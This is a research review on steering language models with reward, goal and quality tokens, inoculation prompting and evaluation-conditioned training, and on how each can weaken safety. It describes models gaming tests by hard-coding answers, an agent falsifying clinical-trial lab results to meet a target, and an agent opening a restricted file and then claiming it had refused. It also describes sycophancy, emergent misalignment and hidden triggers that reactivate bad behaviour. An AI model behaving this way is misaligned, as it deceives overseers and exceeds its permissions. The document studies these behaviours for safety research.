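In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put scores from several reward models at the end of each prompt and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the result. This took at most 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for reinforcement learning. Users divide a total weight of 1 between goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and software turns the weights into requested scores.

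With two objectives, the formula sets the requested score for an objective to the highest in the training data if its weight is 0.5 or more. Below 0.5, the requested score falls in proportion to the weight, reaching the lowest score in the data at a weight of 0. A user who puts all the weight on helpfulness may only mean that harmlessness is unimportant for the task, but this setting prompts the model for the least harmless text it has learned to write.

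That consequence follows from the formula. Yang and colleagues measured average scores from the reward models, which they report followed the users' weights. These averages do not show how many replies were dangerous. Their filter for the model's own samples offers little protection, since it discards a reply only if it scores poorly on every objective, so a harmful reply that is helpful enough stays in the training data.

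### Who should hold the dial

*One Model for All* (2026) distinguishes controllability, where a model's behaviour varies with the user's stated preferences, from alignment with a preference that is fixed for everyone. A harmlessness setting that users control makes safety depend on their preferences instead of being fixed. Letting users choose is easy to defend for humour or length, where the person who chooses also lives with the result, but a dangerous answer often harms people who did not ask for it.

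A separate harmlessness score still has an advantage over a single quality score. Developers can keep harmlessness at its maximum while users adjust the other scores, and they can test whether it stays there. With a single score, they depend on how the scorer weighed safety against helpfulness. But a separate score helps only if someone sets it every time. Guo and colleagues' results with "Helpfulness: 5" show how unsafe a model can become when the harmlessness label is missing.

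Three of the groups that built models with adjustable safety scores warned that users could misuse them. Dong and colleagues suggest limiting which attributes users can control unless they show an acceptable purpose, such as testing a model's defences. Guo and colleagues want developers to think carefully before giving full access. Yang and colleagues note that every method of this kind can be misused and call for additional checks and filters.

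Restricting access to the scores is harder in some designs than in others. SteerLM puts its ratings inside the assistant's turn, after a reserved marker, and the serving software normally writes them. Controllable Preference Optimization puts its labels directly before the user's question, and Rewards-in-Context puts them directly after it. In those two designs, users can type a label almost exactly where it appeared in training, so an operator would have to remove such strings from their messages. NVIDIA published a SteerLM model with 13 billion parameters, and anyone who downloads it can set all seven scores.

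It is sensible for the operator of a hosted service to set the harmlessness score on every request and let users set the other scores. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make such a setting harder to override. An ordinary model infers from the text so far what kind of text should follow, so whoever writes that text can influence what comes next. The paper's model, Mancelle-3B, receives its instructions through a separate network, as a list of features that the next stretch of text should or shouldn't have. The part of the model that writes the text can read this network's output but can't change it.

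They report that its steering withstood hostile prompts that defeated the steering of comparable models. This protection covers features that someone has deliberately set. The model predicts the rest from its own text, so a prompt can presumably still affect them. A separate channel would also transmit a request for harmful text as reliably as a request for safe text, so it matters more who controls the channel.

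### Composing trained tokens

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (January 2026), Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues add new tokens to a finished assistant to combine several requests without retraining the model. The method leaves the assistant's existing parameters unchanged and uses no scorer. The assistant first answers a prompt that comes with a written instruction, such as "Answer in French." Training then adjusts the new token's values until the token leads the same assistant to the same answer without the instruction.

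The researchers trained another token to mean "and", using pairs of behaviours. It also worked for pairs that were not in the training data and for three behaviours at once. Models followed combined requests better with the tokens than with written instructions, and better still with both.

They tested 15 behaviours, all concerning language, length, capitalisation or number of sentences, because a program can check these automatically. None concerned safety. Each token imitates the assistant's response to a written instruction, so it should in principle also reproduce the assistant's refusals. But the training prompts came from a general collection of conversations, which probably contains few harmful requests. No one has yet tested how a token for helpfulness would affect refusals, either alone or combined with one for harmlessness.

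## A token that asks a tool-using agent to succeed

SteerLM's labels rate single replies. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as file commands or web services. A scorer can rate an agent's whole series of actions by checking whether the task got done. A goal token is then meant to make the agent take the kind of actions that ended in success during training.

### Learning which actions go with a high reward

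This approach, return-conditioned learning, comes from work on game-playing programs and robots. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, gave the agent the desired reward as an input, in commands such as "get so much reward within so much time", whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that raise the reward.

The software creates the training commands from the agent's past runs. For any two moments in a run, it adds up the reward the agent earned between them, then trains the agent to repeat its actions when asked for that much reward in that much time. A run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples, and even a poor run teaches the agent how to respond to a request for little reward. After training, a user can ask for more reward than the agent has ever earned. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using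 Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained this way could match or beat some standard algorithms on certain tasks.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) did the same with the type of network used in GPT models. Before each action, the network reads how much reward it still has to earn, and the software subtracts each reward from that amount as the network earns it. In one demonstration, the network was trained only on random walks through a small graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. When asked for the highest possible return, it produced the shortest paths.

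A request for a high return can also go wrong when outcomes depend on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which the training data comes from choosing at random among three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large, and the third never pays exactly 1. A third of the runs that paid 1 therefore came from the second action. An agent trained on this data and asked for a return of 1 takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it learns from.

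This is consistent with Russo's proof that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. The share of runs in which the agent gets exactly 1 rises from 50% to 83%, but the label doesn't record how badly the other runs end. If an agent with real tools takes a dangerous shortcut that usually works, most runs that use the shortcut will also count as successes.

### The two tokens of RC-GRPO

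*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, February 2026) applied the idea to language models that use tools. Its tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with a simulated file system, social media account and ticket system. In a typical task, the agent moves a log file to an archive folder and searches it for the word "Error".

They wanted to fix a weakness in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model makes several attempts at each task, five in this case, and each earns a reward R of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

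A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all five attempts succeed or all five fail, A is 0 for each, so the model learns nothing from the task.

That happens often when developers have first fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, because the model then tends to repeat the same solution. For example, if a model succeeds 90% of the time, all five attempts succeed in 59% of groups of five. RC-GRPO addresses this in two stages.

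1. Fine-tune on successes and failures. The researchers took 800 correct solutions from the benchmark's answer files and 800 failed attempts by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and set aside a tenth of each for testing. At the end of the first user message they added the words "Reward Goal:" and a special token for either high or low reward. In one failed example, the agent copies a file that it should have moved.
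2. Use both tokens in reinforcement learning. For each of the five attempts, the software picks the high-reward or low-reward token with equal probability. The attempt's reward depends only on whether it succeeds, whichever token it got.

Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time with the high-reward token and 10% with the low-reward one. An average attempt then succeeds half the time, and all five attempts have the same result in only 6% of groups. Zhong and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the two success rates differ by d, the expected variance of the rewards within a group is at least

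(G − 1)/G × p(1 − p) × d²

where G is the number of attempts and p is the share that get the high-reward token. With their settings, this comes to 0.2d². The tokens did not work simply by making the model more random, since its randomness fell by about half during training while its rewards rose.

The second stage rewards success equally under both tokens, so it should gradually teach the model to succeed even when asked to fail. A penalty for drifting from the first-stage model slows this. The researchers used the high-reward token in all their final tests, so it is unclear how differently the model still behaved under the two tokens, or how it behaves with neither.

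### Results on multi-turn tool calling

The table shows the share of test tasks that each model completed.

| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.25% | 0.00% |
| Correct solutions, then ordinary GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Correct solutions, then GRPO with both tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled successes and failures, then ordinary GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
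| Labelled successes and failures, then GRPO with both tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

The best commercial model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, completed 61.25% without any training on these tasks.

The test had only 80 tasks, so the second stage's gain over ordinary GRPO amounts to nine tasks for Qwen and two for Llama. The larger gain from labelled fine-tuning is hard to attribute to the tokens, because that version was trained on twice as many examples and went through them five times instead of twice, for five times as much training overall. A fairer comparison would have trained on the same successes and failures without labels.

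### What the token counts as success

The agent earns a reward of 1 if it passes two checks, and 0 otherwise. The final state of the simulated system must match the state that the reference solution produces, and the agent must have made every essential tool call with the right details. If the task is to move a report and delete a temporary file, the agent may do these in either order. If it skips the deletion, or deletes the file and then creates it again, it earns 0.

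Zhong and colleagues don't discuss refusals, but under their definition even a justified refusal would earn 0 unless the reference solution is to do nothing. An agent that declines to delete a file, for example, hasn't made the required call. In the earlier compliance example, the helpfulness scorer gave "high" to 10% of refusals. If that share were zero, exact conditioning on "high" would eliminate refusals, however rarely the model had complied before.

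The low-reward token would have the opposite effect. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, apply Bayes' rule to a request for failure as well. Let π(a) be the probability that the model takes action a, Q(a) the chance that this action leads to success, and V the overall success rate. When the user asks for failure, the probability of a becomes

π(a) × (1 − Q(a)) / (1 − V)

A refusal that can never count as success has Q = 0, so a request for failure makes the refusal more likely. The dangerous request here would be "high reward", whereas with Korbak's tokens it was "bad".

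However, this prediction may not hold for RC-GRPO. It assumes that successes and failures come from the same model, but RC-GRPO's successes came from answer files and its failures from Qwen. The high-reward token may therefore partly mean "write like the answer file". The training tasks also seem to be ordinary office and computing jobs, so the model has to extrapolate to harmful ones. Training did tie the low-reward token to attempts that stopped too early, which resemble refusals more than errors such as a wrong file name do. But a harmful request might differ so much from the training tasks that the model still refuses it.

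The researchers ran no safety test that could answer this question. In their impact statement, they say only that tool-using systems could be misused without safeguards such as access controls and monitoring. A test would need to give the agent harmful tasks with the high-reward token, the low-reward token and no token, and check its actions as well as its final answer. Extra tool calls that leave the final state unchanged don't affect the reward, so an agent could presumably read a private file and still earn a reward of 1.

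A product built like the researchers' test setup would attach the high-reward token to every request, so if the token made the model refuse less often, all users would be affected.

### Training agents on completed tasks

Some of the risk may come from training on completed tasks, with or without a token. Hahm, Min and colleagues (*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, 2025) fine-tuned several models, including the two base models from RC-GRPO, on harmless demonstrations of web browsing and programming. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B carried out 62% of harmful web tasks, up from 24%, and refused 8%, down from 32%. On harmful programming tasks, its refusal rate fell from 15% to 3%.

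Part of the increase in completed harmful tasks reflects greater skill, because the untrained models could hardly browse the web. This is clearest for Qwen2.5-7B, which went from completing 14% of the harmful web tasks before training to 57% after, even though its refusals rose from 3% to 13%. Llama's lower refusal rates are better evidence that training weakened its safety behaviour.

The weakness was mainly at the start of the reply, where, by Bayes' rule, a label should have most of its effect on refusal. When Hahm and colleagues made the fine-tuned Llama agent begin its reply with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its completion rate on harmless web tasks fell from 22% to 10%.

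*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found a similar effect in a larger model. Training Llama 3.3 70B on harmless tool use raised the rate at which it leaked information in a misalignment test from 4.6% to 15.5%. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on search tasks left refusal rates intact by default, but safety fell sharply when a prompt made the model search before it could refuse.

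### Pressure in plain language

People can also ask an agent for success in ordinary words. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, November 2026) tested how the wording of a request affects unsafe tool use. It uses 52 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks, each written in six Korean versions. One version is neutral, and the others add a sentence or two that make the request polite or indirect, cite a superior's orders, stress urgency, or promise that the user will take responsibility.

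Kim ran each request three times on three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, with simulated tools. A run counted as unsafe if the model's tool calls broke a safety rule set in advance, for example by publishing a notice without review.

| Wording | Unsafe runs on harmful tasks (8B / 14B / 32B) | Harmless tasks completed (8B / 14B / 32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0% / 1.9% / 5.1% | 11.5% / 10.9% / 55.1% |
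| Superior's orders | 1.9% / 6.4% / 5.1% | 78.8% / 24.4% / 63.5% |
| Urgency | 5.8% / 10.3% / 15.4% | 64.1% / 32.7% / 29.5% |
| User takes responsibility | 0.6% / 4.5% / 6.4% | 94.2% / 39.7% / 42.3% |

Urgent wording produced the most unsafe runs in all three models. Compared with neutral wording, it made the largest model three times as likely to act unsafely and roughly halved its success on harmless tasks. But wording that helps an agent finish its work doesn't have to make it much less safe. When the user took responsibility, the smallest model completed eight times as many harmless tasks as with neutral wording, while its rate of unsafe runs rose only from zero to 0.6%.

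The evidence on urgency is weak. The urgent version included an instruction to leave procedural checks until later, which amounts to telling the agent to be less careful. In a follow-up, Kim removed that instruction and compared urgency with neutral wording of similar length. Unsafe runs were still more common with urgency in all three comparisons (7.7% against 2.6%, 5.1% against 1.9%, and 8.3% against 6.4%), but none of the differences was statistically significant. For harmful tasks, the model also saw a label naming the type of wording, so the study can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the label.

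When the models had no tools, a simple scorer that matched phrases of compliance and refusal found no unsafe replies. With tools, one model opened a restricted file without approval and then output a statement that it could not carry out the request. A safety test based only on the final reply would have counted this as a refusal.

Demands for a specific result can lead to more serious violations. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which an agent can hit a target only by breaking a rule. In one, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients but only 30 qualify, and an agent overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 candidates. Across the 12 models in the May 2026 version, violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%. Each scenario has one version that demands the result and another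 that only calls it desirable. Eight models committed more violations when the result was demanded, three committed fewer, and Claude Opus 4.7 committed none in either version. Every version included a target, so the benchmark doesn't show how much the targets themselves contributed.

This pressure works differently from a trained token. The model learned the meaning of a phrase such as "this is urgent" from ordinary text, and its refusal training may have included harmful requests with similar phrases. It learns what a high-reward token means only by being trained with that token. When Zhong and colleagues skipped the labelled fine-tuning and introduced their tokens only during reinforcement learning, the tokens brought no improvement. Tuan and colleagues likewise found that their labels had no effect without training.

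The studies of wording therefore don't show how a trained goal token would affect refusals. The token could have a stronger effect than urgent wording, because the model was never trained to refuse requests that contain it, or a weaker one, because the model learned it only on harmless tasks.

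## Labels that tell a model how it will be scored

An agent trained with RC-GRPO gets the high-reward token both in training and in use. Other methods train a model under one label and deploy it under another, or under none, because scoring is often flawed. For example, a program can pass its tests without working, and a rater may prefer flattery to a correction. The training label describes the flaw or asks for the bad behaviour that the flaw rewards. Developers then change or remove the label at deployment and hope that the bad behaviour stops.

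### Asking for bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, developers take training examples of bad behaviour and add an instruction asking for it. They leave the instruction out when they deploy the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently and published it in the same month, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*.

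In a harmless example, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. They paired every training answer with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When they trained with an instruction about capitals instead, the model tested without that instruction answered in Spanish but didn't use capitals.

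The instruction in inoculation prompting is a control token. Korbak and colleagues trained with both "good" and "bad" tokens and then used "good", whereas inoculation prompting trains with only the equivalent of "bad" and then leaves it out.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the bad replies less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose a model would cheat on a programming task 1% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told to cheat. Training reduces a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability. For the decision to cheat, the loss is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so an example with the instruction pushes the model much less towards cheating.

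Several results fit this explanation. An instruction worded much like a working one, but without any mention of the bad behaviour, gave no protection. Instructions that drew more bad behaviour from the untrained model also tended to protect better in three of Wichers and colleagues' settings and on one of two models in a fourth, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the instructions also protected the other model, Qwen-2-7B, which had no instruction tuning and never cheated on programming tasks when told to. Perhaps they made cheating more likely but still too rare to observe.

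Wichers and colleagues trained that model only on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model trained with an inoculation prompt wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained without it. But the method can be sensitive to wording. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

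The method also reduces emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in three datasets, which prevented most of this wider misbehaviour. The models still wrote insecure code, because the instruction described malice in general rather than that specific behaviour.

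Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training. But developers have to know the bad behaviour in advance to write the instruction, and early results from Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training.

In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to produce the bad behaviour when someone asked for it. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, complied more often with harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test of refusal. Two other models complied with these slightly less. The researchers suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful instructions.

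### Describing a stricter evaluator

Evaluation-conditioned training puts a description of the evaluator in front of each training prompt. This works like a quality token, except that it describes the evaluator instead of giving a grade. Developers need to describe honestly how they score, but they don't need to predict the bad behaviour. At deployment, they describe a better evaluator than any they had during training.

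The first account of the method, *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, describes an experiment with about 1,900 short political news articles. Each had one of four slants, from strongly left to strongly right. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on these articles, always with an instruction to write an unbiased article:

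- The first copy got only the instruction.
- The second also got a label that correctly described the slant as the evaluator's point of view.
- The third got such a label too, but chosen at random.

At test time, the second and third copies got a new label describing an unbiased evaluator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, rated the bias of each copy's articles from 0 to 10. The copy trained with correct labels scored 53.9% lower than the one without labels and 41.8% lower than the one with shuffled labels. So the copy with shuffled labels scored about a fifth lower than the one without labels, presumably because its test prompt described an unbiased evaluator in more detail. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the model had learned about the labels.

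However, the Llama model already did well before this training, averaging 2.25 on the bias scale, with 97.5% of its articles passing as objective. The experiment shows that correct labels can limit the damage from biased training data, but not that they can make a model better than it was before training. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that they exaggerated the flaw so that a small experiment could detect an effect. They also point out that proving a real improvement requires an evaluator good enough to recognise it, and the method is meant for cases where no such evaluator exists.

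*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and pairs of prompts from opposite political sides. The model treated both sides evenly in 64.8% of pairs when trained with correct labels, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. Before any of this training, the figure was 82.0%.

Refusals fell as well, from 3.8% without labels to 0.5% with correct labels. The unmodified model refused 8.7% of the time. The questions were political ones that an assistant should normally answer, so fewer refusals were probably an improvement. Harris and colleagues did not test whether the label also reduces refusals of harmful requests.

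Their second experiment dealt with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. It learned by reinforcement learning, and the reward depended on a suggestibility score s between 0.5 and 1.5:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
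| User is wrong | s | 1 |

The label gave s as a percentage, from 33% to 100%. At deployment it said 0%, a value that never appeared in training.

Averaged over all values of s, approving a wrong answer received the same reward as rejecting it, so a model that couldn't see s gained nothing by rejecting wrong answers. Without labels, 47.9% of the model's responses approved a wrong answer. Only about half the users' answers were wrong, so the model approved nearly all the wrong ones, as the original model did. The rate was 47.6% with shuffled labels and averaged 21.6% across nine training runs with correct labels. The model learned to use the label in six of those runs and stayed as sycophantic as before in the other three.

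This experiment is weak evidence that a label can produce better behaviour than the training rewarded. For labels below 67%, s was less than 1, so honesty already earned more reward than agreement, and the model only had to extend that pattern to 0%. According to the first account, the news experiment is stronger evidence because none of its training articles were unbiased. In both experiments, though, no training text carried the deployment label, so the label's effect depends on how the model generalises and can't be predicted from Bayes' rule.

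This approach might not generalise as intended, because the model could learn which evaluators its developers really use and treat the label's description of a perfect one as fiction. Harris and colleagues reply that a label only has to reduce the model's uncertainty about its evaluation, and that the model should learn to use whatever information helps, though they say they remain uncertain. The objection matters most for the ambitious uses they have in mind, since a label might describe a level of checking that no developer could afford.

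Another objection is that the method moves the problem from the reward to the description, which can also be wrong. Harris and colleagues answer that it is easier to describe how one scores than to score correctly, and that the method can be useful without solving the whole problem.

A commenter on the first account worried that the training also teaches a model to exploit weak evaluators, and suggested testing the model with labels that describe such evaluators. The researchers gave no clear reply, but Harris and colleagues' results support the concern. Their model approved more wrong answers as the label described a more suggestible evaluator. The label was ordinary text at the start of the prompt, so a user could presumably type a high value. The paper's ethics statement acknowledges that someone could use the method to optimise a model for weak oversight while hiding its failures.

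### Telling a model that it already has the score

*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a different use of such statements. The method is named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. If flawed scoring is going to teach a model to chase scores anyway, developers can prepare a harmless form of that motive in advance, a preference for a high score that doesn't extend beyond the current task. At deployment, they tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. The preference should then stop affecting its actions, and its other aims should guide them instead.

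Unlike a goal token, which requests a high score, this deployment prompt removes the model's reason to pursue one. The prompt works only if the model treats its developers' promise as true and reward hacks in order to get a high score. The promise won't affect a model that has merely learned a habit of ending programs early to pass tests.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports the first experiments, with Llama 3.3 70B.

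1. Teach the model about a character. The researchers trained it on invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI with a mild wish for high scores that developers can satisfy.
2. Give it a warm start. They fine-tuned it on 200 programming problems in which PRISM-4 has not yet got its score and decides to cheat.
3. Run reinforcement learning with faulty tests. One test for each problem had an error, so a correct program could not earn the reward. The system prompt said that the score was still open.
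4. Change the prompt. On new problems, the system prompt said that the model would get full marks regardless.

The table compares how often the models still cheated at test time.

| Training | Reward hacking at test time |
|---|---|
| Spillway training | about 10% |
| Spillway training without the warm start | about 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | about 50% |
| Inoculation prompt naming the specific cheat | about 0% |

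The first and third rows are not a fair comparison, because the spillway model had two extra stages of training before reinforcement learning and the inoculated models had none. The warm start used the same cheat that reinforcement learning later rewarded, hard-coding the expected answers, so the model already cheated about 40% of the time when reinforcement learning began and had less left to learn. In these experiments, models that learned less cheating during reinforcement learning generally also cheated less at test time, though some runs were exceptions.

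The prompt that named the cheat had a similar advantage because it made the model cheat often from the start. In practice, developers who know the cheat that precisely could usually filter it out or penalise it.

Two commenters asked whether the spillway story mattered, or whether any change of prompt between training and test would have reduced cheating. The run without the warm start is some evidence against the second possibility, because it had the same change of prompt and the model still cheated almost every time. But the warm start may simply have tied cheating to the sentence about the open score. When the score was open, the finished model cheated even on easy tasks with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned full marks, so pursuit of the score alone would not explain the cheating. One commenter proposed training and testing with two unrelated prompts, which would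 help settle the question.

The experiment doesn't show whether the model stays useful. All its training problems had faulty tests, so the model learned nothing worthwhile, and the best model available was the untrained Llama, which did not cheat by default. Redwood Research worries that a model may link the skills it gains in reinforcement learning to the pursuit of a score, and so put in less effort once it has been promised one. Developers could offer a further reward for good work, but that could bring the cheating back.

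### Models that pass ordinary tests

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three common remedies for emergent misalignment. Developers can mix the bad data with harmless data, train on harmless data afterwards, or change the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. Inoculation prompting is an example of the third. All three remedies can leave the bad behaviour in the model, and it can return when a prompt resembles the training prompt.

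The researchers asked open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", first in the usual way and then with a cue from the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in four of their experiments.

| Remedy | Cue in the test prompt | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | Request to format the answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
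| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | The same | near zero | 0.4% |
| Insecure code with a stated educational purpose (GPT-4.1) | Mention of preparing a class | near zero | 7.1% |
| Inoculation prompt against a Hitler persona (GPT-4.1) | The inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

The cue brought back broad misbehaviour, including in answers that had nothing to do with code. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip. The usual tests would not have revealed this misalignment, and the model scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

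Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better than mixing, leaving a rate of only 0.4% even with the cue. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that their harmlessness label almost stopped working after ordinary preference training, although a little of the effect survived here.

The last row comes from a dataset in which a few answers, all in an unusual format, match Hitler's biography. When tested with that format, models trained without inoculation said their name was Hitler in 31% of replies. Training with the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", prevented most of these replies when the researchers tested without the prompt. When they tested with it, the models called themselves Hitler in nearly every reply.

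Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. The effect varied widely between training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others claimed it up to 90% of the time. A second, differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only system prompts very close to it restored the persona.

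These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its reinforcement learning. But Anthropic tested its models without the inoculation prompt, so the figure measures their default behaviour and doesn't show how they would behave with the prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that training closer to Anthropic's leaves less misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt and then tested it with that prompt. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if it had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on another model's plain answers and 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning explained that the user wanted a wrong answer.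 None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they only approximate Anthropic's method.

### Clean data that creates a trigger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing in harmless data can create a problem as well as hide one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking under an inoculation prompt which said that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. That prompt is close to a goal token in plain English. They mixed in clean examples, which were the model's own answers to similar tasks under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

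Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them showed reward hacking, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 did, the rate was 15.7%, more than twice as high. Under the normal assistant prompt it was 4.5%, so a test without the inoculation prompt would have detected little misalignment. These are the highest rates each run reached during training, so they are somewhat pessimistic.

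The explanation is that a model needs contrast to learn what a label means. If every example has both the task and the label, the model can't tell which of them goes with the bad behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the label show that the task isn't responsible, so the label must be. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the strength of the learned trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

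Here n_p is the number of bad examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's tendency to keep its original behaviour on the task and on the label, respectively, and c is much larger than a because the label is a small part of the prompt.

They illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 bad examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03 however many are added.

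An experiment with the same numbers of examples gave a similar result. The bad examples were lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to answer in German, and each prompt contained the name Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without that name were added to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others. Training longer on the original lists did not have this effect, so the ordinary lists were responsible.

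In the reward-hacking experiment, clean data that was less closely matched had less effect. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the matched answers, and 6.0% when maths problems did. The formula also can't explain why Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, learned German from bad examples alone when it had 50,000 of them. The language-model experiments all used small models and purpose-built data.

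Training with quality tokens deliberately contrasts good examples with bad ones. Korbak and colleagues' "good" and "bad" sentences came from the same documents, which is close to ideal for teaching a model what "bad" means. Inoculation prompting also creates this contrast when developers add the instruction only to the bad examples in a larger dataset.

### Labels that users cannot type

Another weakness of an inoculation prompt in plain English is that any user can type it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples under neutral, unrelated and opposite prompts, so that fewer prompts set off the behaviour. One variant also adds a password to the instruction. The model is trained on bad examples only with the right password, and on clean examples with a wrong password or none. The operator can then block the right password.

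In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the instruction with a new token. They first train only the token's embedding, using pairs of answers with and without the bad behaviour. Then they fine-tune the model on the bad examples, with the token as the whole system prompt, and delete the token's embedding before deployment. Token Inoculation uses a related method to tie dangerous knowledge to a token.

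They compared their token with an English label that also had clean examples alongside it. In one test, they trained Qwen3.6-27B on reckless advice about extreme sports. When a user typed the English label, 32% of answers were misaligned if the model had been trained with that label, and 0.1% if it had been trained with the new token. Across the informative comparisons with three models, 12 to 32% of answers were misaligned with the English label and at most 8% with the token.

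The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. After training with the token, Qwen agreed with a wrong answer 61.5% of the time when the prompt asked it to, compared with 50.3% after training with the English label. The behaviour also remains in the model after the token is gone. When Africa and Holmes gave an attacker the models' parameters and let a program search for an effective prompt, the search brought back much of the reckless advice in Gemma and some in OLMo, another open model, but none in Qwen.

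Even without an attack, ordinary words can trigger the behaviour tied to a hidden token. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training in which a "quarantine token" marked the context for bad behaviour. Test prompts without the token still raised misalignment if they contained a similar cue, such as a statement that the assistant was in quarantine mode. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the trained behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state close to the one it had in training. Similarity of internal state predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning, although the evidence is a correlation from two behaviours and one family of models.

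### Testing with the training label

A safety test that leaves out the training label measures only the default behaviour, which is what these methods are designed to improve. Developers therefore also need to test each label they used in training, along with paraphrases, opposites and harmless prompts of the same form. Harris and colleagues did part of this by testing every level of suggestibility, which is how they found that sycophancy increased under permissive labels.

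The tests also need enough samples. After training on harmless chats, 0.4% of answers given with the cue were still misaligned, or about ten of the 2,400 that Dubiński and colleagues collected. A tester who collected only 100 answers would see no misaligned ones about two times out of three.

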